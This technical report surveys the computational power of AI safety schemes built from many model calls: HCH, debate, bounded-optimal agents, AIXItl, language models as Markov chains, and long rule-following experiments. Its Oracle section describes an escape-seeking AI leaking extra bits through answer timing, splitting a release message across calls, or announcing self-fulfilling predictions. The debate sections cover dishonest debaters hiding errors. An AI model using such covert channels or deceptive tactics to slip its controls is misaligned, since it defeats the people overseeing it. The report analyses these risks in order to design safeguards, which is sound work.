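Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. In the proof, each question contains a snapshot of the machine, with its state, the symbol under the head, and the tape on both sides. H works out the next snapshot, asks M about it, and returns M's answer. Once the machine accepts or rejects, each call returns the result to the call above it. The machine may run for exponentially many steps, but its whole tape must fit in one message. H asks only one sub-question per call, so the proof doesn't use branching.

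In a follow-up the same year, Hubinger used branching to reach EXP, the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in exponential time. A machine can fill an exponentially long tape in that time, so a snapshot no longer fits into a message. The address of a single cell still does, so H can ask what cell j contains at time i.

Take a machine that starts in state A, replaces every 0 with a 1 and every 1 with a 0, and moves right after each replacement. The table shows three steps on the input 101. (Hubinger numbers the cells from the current position of the head, but fixed numbers are easier to follow.)

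| Time | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head in state A | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 0 | 0, head in state A | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, head in state A | blank |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | blank, head in state A |

To find out what is in cell 2 at time 2, H asks about cells 1, 2 and 3 at time 1. Cell 1 holds a 0 and the head, which is in state A. Cell 2 holds a 1, and cell 3 is blank. In state A the head moves right, so at time 2 cell 2 holds its old 1 and the head. Asking about a cell and its two neighbors is always enough, because the head moves at most one cell per step. When the question is about time 0, H reads the answer from the input. To solve the original problem, H calculates a time by which the machine must have stopped and asks for its state at that time.

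For a run of 1,024 steps, the time and the cell number take 10 bits each. With three sub-questions at every step, the tree has 3^1,024 leaves, or about 10^488. But there are only about a million different questions (1,024 × 1,024), so a program that stores and reuses answers needs about a million calls. At one second per call, this would take 12 days, or 17 minutes if the program made the calls for each time step in parallel. The loop with named entries needs only 1,024 calls for the same run, because it makes no calls for cells that stay the same.

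Hubinger proved only lower bounds. For weak HCH, EXP is also an upper bound, provided that every chain of sub-questions ends. There are at most exponentially many messages of polynomial length, so one machine can keep a table of all possible questions. It goes through the table repeatedly and answers each question once the table contains the answers to its sub-questions. Every pass fills in at least one entry until the original question is answered, so the procedure takes exponential time.

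With pointers, a simple chain is enough for every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine always answers correctly in finitely many steps. Hubinger stores the machine's tape on each side of the head as its own linked list, in which each entry holds one symbol and a pointer to the next entry. When the head moves right, H adds the symbol just written to the front of the left-hand list and takes the first symbol off the right-hand list. H doesn't open the rest of either list, so the work per step doesn't grow with the tape.

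This requires unlimited storage behind the pointers, as with the queue and the named entries. Pointers also make stored answers more useful. Ought notes that if a person answers without opening a pointer, the program can reuse that answer for any text the pointer might stand for.

### What changes when messages have a fixed length

In the theorems, messages may grow with the original question. If their length is fixed, a deterministic respondent without memory can receive only finitely many questions, so weak HCH computes a finite table, like a single call, and is not Turing-complete. (The stack-like subtasks in Viriyasuthee's Quest Graphs can at least handle inputs of any length, because the agent reads the input from outside piece by piece.)

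This limit hardly matters in practice, because time for the calls would run out long before the addresses became too long for the prompt. An address with 1,000 bits for the time and 1,000 for the cell takes 118 tokens and is enough for a run of 2^1,000 steps, or about 10^301. Even with stored answers, such a run could require 2^2,000 calls.

Errors would also end the computation much earlier. If errors are independent and a single wrong cell spoils the result, the run of 1,024 steps has an even chance of success only when the respondent makes at most about one error in 1.5 million answers.

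At temperature zero, however, errors are not independent. If ordinary code handles the addresses, as it does with the named entries, the universal machine with 15 states produces only 368 different prompts, one for each possible content of three neighbouring cells. A wrong answer to a prompt recurs whenever that prompt does, so asking again doesn't help. A developer could test all 368 prompts in advance, but most tasks people would give such a tree, such as summarising a book, don't break down into a few hundred questions.

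### Objections to the theorems

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader argued that the theorems undermine the safety arguments for these training proposals. The reader reasoned that the proposals would solve problems outside P at their optimum, and that nobody can build a machine that does this. Because the safety arguments concern the optimum, they would not cover the models that developers would actually train.

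Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum do not automatically apply to real models, and saw this as a reason to also look for guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Another commenter compared the theorems to convergence proofs for learning algorithms, which assume unlimited data and computing power but still give some reason to trust an algorithm.

The reader's first premise is too strong, because a laptop can solve small instances of problems outside P. But the objection does identify a real gap between the tree, which spreads its work over many calls, and the trained model M, which has to answer the original question in a single call with a time limit. If that call can do about 10^18 operations, M could simulate a run of 1,024 steps but not one of 2^1,000 steps. The result about EXP therefore describes the tree or an ideal M, and no model with a fixed time limit can match it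 on inputs of every length.

Another objection was to the assumption that H can solve every problem in P. One commenter could solve small instances of NP-complete logic puzzles but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. The same commenter read the theorems as analogies for how a scheme could help people answer harder questions, and Hubinger described them in similar terms. On this reading, proofs that simulate Turing machines are less convincing than the original proof for debate, because nobody expects people to answer real questions one tape cell at a time.

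### Debate

A debate follows a single path through the tree of questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models, A and B, argue for opposite answers, and a judge with much less computing power decides who wins. Debate is a multi-call procedure in which ordinary code passes the messages and the rules determine what each model sees.

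*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which A claims to know how a computation ends. For a run of 1,024 steps, A first states the machine's full configuration after 512 steps. If A's claim is false, at least one of the two halves must contain an error. B chooses a half, A states the configuration in the middle of it, and they repeat this with smaller and smaller pieces. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

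The following table compares debate with HCH, on the assumption that the models play or imitate perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

| Arrangement | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| A model that imitates one person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP, where a yes answer has a proof that a machine can check in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | All decidable problems |

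In cross-examination, the judge or a debater can question a separate copy of a model that has not seen the rest of the debate. The copies cannot coordinate their answers, so it is harder for them to keep false claims consistent.

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters here because an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps to refute a lie. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate with cross-examination can settle any problem that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time. A writes down the whole computation, B names the step it claims is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant.

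The computation may include human judgements, which the theory treats as a black box that takes a text and returns yes or no. The method needs two debaters because of this black box. Without one, a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE (the theorem IP = PSPACE). But Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem fails once computations can consult a black box. Its proof rewrites the computation as algebra, which is impossible for a black box.

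People sometimes disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for random answers. Suppose A is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. B can stop the debate here, and A wins if the actual share of raters who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

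Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if every judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K · δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 judgements of the disputed step, or about 20 million. The theorem is about how the number of judgements grows, so a more careful analysis might reduce this figure considerably.

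Doubly-efficient debate works only for answers that a person could in principle check by reading a complete written argument of polynomial length. Nayebi objects that this excludes problems that a model can solve efficiently but that have no such argument. The proofs also assume that human judgements are correct and unbiased. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

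### Errors that neither debater can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work, which debates can avoid by splitting a claim into parts. But this lets a dishonest debater hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose A claims that the 617-digit product of two large primes is prime. A divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. B can show with a fast standard test that the number isn't prime, so one of A's claims about the ranges must be false. But B would have to factor the number to find out which one. If B instead guesses which half contains a factor at each of about 1,000 halvings, the chance of reaching the error is about one in 2^1,000.

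*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task. A, the prover, splits a claim into q smaller claims. B, the estimator, gives a probability for each one and no longer has to locate the error. A then picks one of these claims to pursue and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. If A is right about the direction, A's reward increases with the gap between B's probability and the next round's result or, in the last round, a human judgement.

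If one of q claims is false and neither side can tell which, B can give each claim a 1/q probability of being false. The claim that A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 1/q and A earns little. In a code review, B could express doubt about a program without finding the bug, and A would have to provide enough tests to make the program credible even if some of them were unreliable.

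An honest prover can win only if the argument does not depend too heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ. If each smaller claim changes its truth value with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ · ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of this condition.

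For an argument with d levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the probability that the prover's answer is right and η is a small allowance. The prover therefore has an incentive to answer correctly, but the incentive may be very weak.

In the earlier example, A splits a run of 1,024 steps into halves. The claim that the whole run is correct depends on both halves, so ρ is 2, and with ten levels the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. A useful training signal takes on the order of 2^10 debates, about as many as the run has steps, so for exact computations like this one the method saves nothing over checking every step. It helps when a claim rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold without some of them, so that ρ is much smaller than q. For mathematical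 claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require formal proofs that a computer can check.

They describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but the factor between them can be large. The estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), which is 64 for two smaller claims and about a billion for ten. It also grows with 1/η², where η must be smaller than the prover's guaranteed reward. In the example with halves, 1/η² is therefore more than four million.

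The proof does not give a practical way to build the estimator. It adjusts the estimator's probabilities step by step until the prover cannot tell them from the truth, and each adjustment requires correct answers that would take exponential computing power to obtain. The proof shows that an estimator of the stated size exists, but not that training will find it.

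## Modelling an AI system as a bounded formal agent

So far, this report has treated calls, loops and trees as ways to compute an answer. An AI system that repairs software or trades shares also acts, observes the result and acts again, and a good action may be worthless if it comes too late. Theorists had formal models of such agents, with limits on time and program length, long before today's language models.

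### The rule and the program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent at two levels. The agent function is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. The agent program is code that runs on a particular machine M and produces the actions. In each time step, the machine takes the program, its current internal state and the newest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new state and an action:

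M(program, state, observation) = (new state, action).

If the program is still working, the action is to do nothing.

Every program produces an agent function, but not every agent function can be produced by a program on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian call those that can be feasible. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, whereas a feasible agent function needs a program that returns it at the right time. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find a perfect move, but it would run out of time in a tournament game.

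The designer scores the resulting course of events with a utility function. A perfectly rational agent has the highest expected score of all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent has the highest expected score that any program can achieve on the given machine:

best program = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected score in the set of environments E. Earlier definitions of rationality asked for the best action, or for the best amount of deliberation before each action. But working out how long to deliberate also takes time, so Russell and Subramanian optimise over whole programs instead.

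A bounded-optimal program always exists on a machine with finite memory, but the definition doesn't provide a way to find it. A computer with 8 MB of program memory stores 2^26 bits, so it has at most 2^(2^26) possible programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected tournament result.

Russell and Subramanian construct the best program for some simple machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. The sorter has several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, and uses the best result available at the deadline. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline falls at a random moment within ten seconds. Running all three in this order scores 0.25 on average, as does running the five-second procedure alone, and no other order does better. The seven-second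 procedure gives the best answers but scores only 0.21 on its own, because it finishes in time in 30% of cases.

With a language model, one has to decide what counts as the machine. For a developer, the machine is the hardware and network design and the program is the weights, while for a user, the machine is the finished model and the program is the prompt. There are finitely many possible weight settings and prompts, so the developer and the user each have a bounded-optimal choice for any task with a numerical score. Training and prompt writing are searches for that choice, and neither is guaranteed to find it.

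### AIXItl

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, acts in an unknown environment. It gives the weight 2^−q to every q-bit program that could have produced its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No algorithm can compute these expectations exactly. Hutter therefore described a computable version, now called AIXItl, first in the report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and later that year in the shorter *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*.

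AIXItl considers only programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle of action and observation. Each program has to return an action together with a rating, which is the future reward it predicts for itself. To prevent boasting, AIXItl admits a program only if there is a formal proof, of at most a set length, that the program never rates itself above its true expected reward under the universal weighting. The algorithm works as follows:

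- before the first action, go through all strings of the set length, keep those that are valid proofs of this kind, and collect the programs they are about
- discard programs longer than l bits
- in each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps, and give a rating of zero to any that has not finished
- take the action of the program with the highest rating, read the next observation, and start the next cycle.

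Each cycle of AIXItl takes about 2^l · t steps. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. The factor 2^l resembles the one in universal search. To include a language model with 8 × 10^12 bits of weights, this factor would have to be 2^8,000,000,000,000. AIXItl's own code is short, since its length grows only with the logarithms of the limits.

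AIXItl is not bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense. It competes with programs that take t steps per cycle but needs 2^l times as many steps itself, so it could not run in time on a machine just fast enough for those programs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's fuller account from 2007, suggests that there may be no agent that takes only t steps and is at least as good as every other such agent.

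The optimality theorem proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any admissible program. A language model could write excellent software without any proof of its expected reward. It would be admissible with a rating of zero, since zero never overstates the reward, but AIXItl would choose any program with a positive rating over it. With fixed limits, the theorem therefore doesn't show that AIXItl would do better than existing language models, even ignoring its running time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that some programs might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them.

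### The language model as a Markov chain

Both theories leave open what the program looks like inside. For a language model that keeps writing, the simplest description is a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of the window. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, distinguishes the network, which he calls Static GPT, from the running system, Dynamic GPT. At each step, Dynamic GPT adds a token at the end of the window and deletes the one at the front. Nardo argues that people tend to overlook the deletion because every model does it in the same way. For GPT-3, with a window of 2,048 tokens, he counts about 10^9628 states. Specifying one of them takes about 4 kB. (The post has 31 kB, probably a confusion of bits and bytes.)

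Such a system can get stuck because text is deleted from its window. If the window contains only zeros and the model writes another zero, the window is unchanged, so the model receives the same input whether it has written five thousand zeros or five million.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) formalise this description in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. The window grows with each step until it is full, and from then on the system moves only among full windows. They prove that the system has exactly one stationary distribution, meaning a set of long-run probabilities for the windows that does not depend on the prompt. On this account, the system eventually leaves the string of zeros as long as every token has a positive probability, however small.

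At temperature zero, the system always ends up repeating itself, and different prompts can lead to different cycles, so the trap can be permanent. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the usual conditions for ruling out such traps in a simpler model that counts how often each token follows a short context. The model must be able to reach every context from every other, and it must not cycle with a fixed period.

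Zekri and colleagues also tested how temperature affects how fast a model converges. They trained a very small model, with a window of three tokens and therefore 14 possible states, on a sequence of 40 binary digits. The model reached the stationary distribution after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after about 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

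For large models, the theorem of Zekri and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. After n steps, the distance from the stationary distribution is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/N⌋ − 1), where N is the window size and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in N steps. The probabilities of all possible next windows add up to 1, so ε is at most 1 divided by the number of possible windows. For GPT-6 Astra, with the vocabulary assumed here, this limit is 2^−17,850,000, and the bound stays close to 1 for more than 2^17,850,000 steps. In one of their plots, Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million, which is far too high for any large model. Actual convergence may be faster than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the prompt's influence disappears completely in a real run.

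The stationary distribution describes a system that generates text forever, and a single call usually ends too soon for this long-run behaviour to matter. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) models a call as a chain that ends when the model produces a stop symbol or reaches the length limit. The end is an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves, so in the long run every call has finished.

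### The language model as a bounded universal machine

The weights are fixed in the Markov chain. *Proof idea*, an early sketch of the argument that Goodfire later developed, treats the weights as a program and the Transformer as the machine that runs it. The network's output goes back into its input for a fixed number of forward passes. *Proof idea* claims that this makes the Transformer equivalent to a universal Turing machine with three limits. The number and precision of the weights limit program length, the number of passes limits running time, and the window size and network width limit memory.

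These limits resemble l and t in AIXItl. For the model in the examples, the program has up to 8 × 10^12 bits and runs for at most 128,000 passes per call. AIXItl tries all programs within its limits, whereas a trained model contains only the one that training found.

The sketch uses this claim to argue that learning by adjusting a network's weights approximates Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that averages over all programs and gives short ones more weight. A commenter on the post accepts that Transformers may be a universal class of models but disputes the step to Solomonoff induction. In Solomonoff induction, short programs count for more because the theorist chose an initial weighting that favours them. With continuous network weights, the initial weighting has only a constant effect on the prediction error, while a different term grows with the amount of data. This objection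 doesn't affect the comparison with a bounded machine, which remains unproven.

### Finite-state agents and the parity of a stream

At temperature zero, a model with a finite window can also be seen as a finite-state machine that responds to observations. In *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a 2026 post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, Vardhan determines which behaviours such an agent can have. Two histories are equivalent if the same further observations would always lead to the same actions after either one. Vardhan proves that a finite-state agent can carry out a rule exactly when the rule gives one action after each observation, never changes earlier actions, and has only finitely many classes of equivalent histories. In the proof, each class becomes one state of the machine.

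Suppose an agent receives a stream of bits and must report after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. Two states are enough because there are only two classes of histories, those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number.

An agent that sees only the last N observations cannot keep track of whether a stream of bits contains an odd number of ones. If N is 3, the streams 0000 and 1000 look the same to it after the fourth bit, but only 1000 does. For random bits, its accuracy falls to 50% as soon as the stream is longer than N, even if N is a million.

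A language model with a window of only two tokens can do it using the method described earlier for finite-state machines, with the last parity it wrote as the state. On the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, it works as follows.

| New bit | Window (last parity, new bit) | Parity the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The model needs a table with only four entries, one for each possible window. The model works because it can carry one bit forward, and a much longer window that contained only observations would not help.

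This memory also preserves mistakes. A wrong parity makes all later ones wrong until another mistake reverses it. If the model errs independently with probability e at each step, its parity is right after n bits with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2. With one error in a million steps, this probability is 57% after a million bits. An agent that only looks at recent observations would lose its old mistakes along with the older bits.

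Vardhan also compares agents with specifications, which list the acceptable actions after each history. A set of agents strongly enforces a specification if, for every history and every acceptable response to it, some agent in the set gives that response. The set realises the specification if, in addition, none of its agents ever gives an unacceptable response. Suppose an agent has to report whether the number of ones so far is a perfect square. For any history, some finite-state agent has enough states to count the ones in it, so the set of all finite-state agents strongly enforces this specification. No set of finite-state agents realises it, because every member would have to be right on histories of all lengths, and no finite-state agent is.

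Vardhan's own example for this gap is less convincing. It requires the action string after n observations to be n − 1 zeros followed by a 1. The agent must have output 1 after one observation and 01 after two, so even an agent with unlimited memory would fail, because it would have to take back its first action. The perfect-square rule, which Vardhan uses elsewhere in the post, does separate the two notions by memory alone.

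The difference matters for testing because a developer could show that, for every test history, some version of a system responds correctly, and still have no single version that responds correctly to all of them.

### Choosing the unit

Whether a system can track parity depends on where one draws its boundary.

| Unit | What it keeps from earlier bits | Can it track the parity of a stream of any length? |
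|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Only what is in the window | No, if the window holds only observations |
| Call | The prompt and the text written so far | No, only if the whole stream fits into the prompt |
| Multi-call procedure | Whatever the context manager stores, here one token | Yes |
| Procedure plus an environment that keeps what it writes | Whatever the environment returns | Yes, even if the procedure stores nothing |

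In the last row, the agent might write the parity on a notepad and see the notepad again with the next bit. In reply to a reader, Vardhan agrees that if the environment records an agent's actions and later shows them to it, the agent and environment together can do more than any finite-state machine. His theorem still describes the agent's internal memory correctly, but it doesn't limit the combined system. The same question about the agent's boundary arose in the hierarchy of Koohestani and colleagues, with an agent that saves its notes on a disk.

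A forward pass may be the right unit to analyse for a question about the model's weights. For a question about whether a coding agent could carry out a long plan, the unit must include the agent's files, because an agent that retains nothing between calls can still read its plan from disk.

Nardo similarly argues, in discussing safety, that even if researchers understood every part of the network, the running system might remain hard to predict, because simple rules can produce complex behaviour when applied repeatedly. The queue construction described earlier supports this, since no general method can predict whether the resulting system will ever halt, even though anyone can read its 2,027 rules. Nardo also calls the running system "practically Turing-complete", which for a finite Markov chain can only mean that the window is large enough for many practical computations.

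### What finiteness offers a verifier

A verifier can in principle check whether a finite system can ever reach an unsafe state, but whether this is practical depends on the number of states. With a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens, a window of N tokens has 2^(17N) possible contents. At a million forward passes per second, checking all of them would take about five hours for a window of two tokens, 71 years for three, and more than nine million years for four. Sampling also covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Zekri and colleagues compare the 5 × 10^11 tokens of GPT-3's training data with about 10^9632 possible transitions between its windows.

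Even the theoretical consequences of finiteness can depend on the number of states. Russell and Subramanian cite a result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If unbounded players repeat the game a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. Neyman proved that finite-state players have an essentially cooperative equilibrium if their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A language model with 2^17,850,000 states would satisfy such a condition only in games of many millions of rounds, so its finite memory is no reason to expect cooperation in shorter games.

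A verifier gains much more if the system can reach only a few states. In the parity example, ordinary code could ensure that each window contains exactly one earlier parity and one new bit. Testing all four combinations at temperature zero would then establish that the model is right on streams of every length, provided the service behaves the same way each time. The simulation with named entries had the same advantage, with 29 possible prompts. The guarantee depends on restricting what can enter the window, so it would apply equally to a model with a much larger window, but it would no longer hold once a web page or a user's message could enter.

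Another approach is to infer something about an agent's structure from its behaviour. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, also from the Dovetail fellowship, models policies as finite automata and looks for conditions under which robust behaviour alone reveals something about how a policy works. Finiteness helps with the proofs in work of this kind, and nobody has to list the states.

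### An Oracle with a short list of answers

Restricting a system's output is another way to limit what has to be checked. In this literature, an Oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it prefers escape to any other outcome, and that at least one possible answer would persuade its users to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a fixed list of outputs that people consider safe.

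If the list has 2^b entries, each answer conveys at most b bits, whatever the model's training or goals. The Oracle also cannot return a program that is missing from the list. Some entries may be long programs, but people could inspect them beforehand. This is a much stronger restriction than the description-length bound for an ordinary call, which still allows almost any program that fits within the output limit. However, the b-bit limit holds only if the system has no other way to send information. If it can also choose among 64 different delays before answering, each answer can carry up to six more bits.

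Limiting the number of bits in an answer does not limit its consequences. "Yes" is one bit, whether the question is about tomorrow's weather or launching a missile. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that one could build the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. But that length depends on how the users have agreed to respond. If a company runs program number 7 whenever the Oracle answers "7", three bits are enough to start a program of any size. It seems safer to review each answer on the list together with the action that will follow it.

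Announcing an answer can also make it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate companies whose profits depend on public predictions. The profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6, and 10.5 if the Oracle predicts 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would therefore learn to announce 10.5, which would raise the profit by three quarters. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking a low-bandwidth Oracle only questions whose best answer doesn't change when an answer is announced.

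Repeated questions weaken the limit, because k answers can convey up to k · b bits. Suppose developers trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two halves may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. At five bits per answer, a 10 kB program takes 16,000 answers to transmit, and the longest program that one ordinary call can return takes 435,200. A busy service gives that many answers quickly, and so could a tree of calls like HCH.

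To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the Oracle's reward to depend only on its current answer. They also want users to check and reward each answer before asking the next question. If two Oracles receive their rewards only after both have answered, each can contribute half of a message that gets them released.

The first condition concerns the Oracle's goals, so it is hard to confirm for a trained language model. Separate calls can produce the parts of one message without communicating, because they all compute the same function F. If each prompt reveals the question's number, F can return the corresponding five bits of a fixed text. The reward rule is meant to remove the incentive to do this, but it would still be possible.

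The second condition suits questions that divide into parts that can be answered separately. For example, users can check each factor of a number as soon as they receive it. Software rarely divides this way into five-bit pieces, because nobody can test the first five bits of a program before the rest arrives.

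## Experiments in which models carry out long computations

For every finite table of rules, there is a network that follows it, but developers train their networks, and no proof shows which rules a trained network follows. In 2023 and 2024, Schuurmans and his colleagues tested whether trained models follow the rules of a universal machine. Other researchers have since tested how long models can follow simple rules before making a mistake.

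### Checking the rules of a universal machine

In the first experiment, Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, as the processor in the system with named entries. Python code managed the tape and parsed the answers, so the model only had to evaluate a condition. In simplified notation, the prompt for state A with a 1 under the head ends like this:

- result = "next state B, write 0, move right"
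- if 1 == 1 then result = "next state A, write 1, move right"

The condition is true, so the second text is the correct answer. If the head were over a 0, the condition would be 0 == 1, and the first text would be correct.

Schuurmans ran the model at temperature zero on each of the 29 possible prompts, and it answered all 29 correctly. But every prompt opened with the same 13 worked examples, each identical to one of the 29 test cases, so the model could have copied the answer in those 13 cases. The other 16 are better evidence that it applied the pattern.

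The result was fragile. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, that the prompts had to be terse, and that the model could not reliably handle conditions with an "else" branch. A smaller universal machine, with six states and four symbols, needs three conditions per state, and he could make it work only by adding extra states.

In the second experiment, Schuurmans and colleagues used no parsing code, and the surrounding code only managed the queue. They used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and represented each of the 262 symbols as a pair of tokens. Each prompt consisted of copies of the complete list of 2,027 rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the queue. At temperature zero and with fixed random seeds, the model gave the right answer for all 2,027 pairs.

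The prompt contained every answer, so the model only had to find the matching rule and copy its right-hand side. Schuurmans and colleagues show that even a 4-gram model, which uses a table to predict each token from the previous three, can be universal in the same way.

Both works base their claims on these checks. If the same prompt always leads to the same answer, passing them guarantees correct computations of every length. A long run would be weaker evidence in one respect, since it might never use some of the rules. But one round of checks cannot establish that the service is perfectly repeatable. If errors occur at random and equally often for every rule, a model with an error rate of 0.15% would pass a round of 2,027 checks about one time in twenty, and a model with an error rate of 10% would pass a round of 29 about as often.

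A long run with the queue would also be expensive. Moving the head one place to the right on a ring of 1,000 symbols takes 998,004,000 calls. The model has to read the rules in each call, and they take up at least 12,000 tokens, so it would read about 12 trillion tokens in total. Even at $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost more than a million dollars, unless the service charged less for repeated text.

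Both models are old by late-2026 standards. In 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues expected almost all released models to pass such a test, but they had not tried any others and thought each might need its own prompt. They also conjectured that a model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If so, passing the test is little evidence of what a model has learned.

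### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. For an even chance of success, the error rate per step must be at most about 0.69/n (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

| Steps | Chance of no error at 99.9% per step | Error rate that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
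| 100 | 90% | 7 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 7 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 7 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Less than 10^−434 | 7 in 10 million |

For the single move of the head that takes 998,004,000 calls, the error rate would have to be below 7 in 10 billion.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every error is fatal, and both assumptions often fail. Errors may be correlated, especially at temperature zero, and some can be corrected. A programmer can find and fix a bug an hour after introducing it, whereas a wrong state in a simulated Turing machine usually makes all the later steps wrong. The table is therefore a reasonable guide for procedures that follow exact rules and can't check for errors, but it is too pessimistic for many other tasks.

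### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known test of following rules over many steps is the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them to the third peg one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the smaller disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1, the fewest possible.

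In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used this puzzle and three others to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each paired with a version that does not reason at length. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. For each puzzle size, the researchers examined 25 answers per model and checked every move with a simulator, accepting solutions that were longer than necessary.

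Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but with eight or more disks its accuracy was close to zero. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed, at a size that depended on the model. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far from their token limit. When the prompt included the solution algorithm, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

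Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models have a fundamental limit in reasoning. Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came from the design of the test. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Among other things, Lawsen objected to the length of the answers, estimated at ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
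|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 163,830 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

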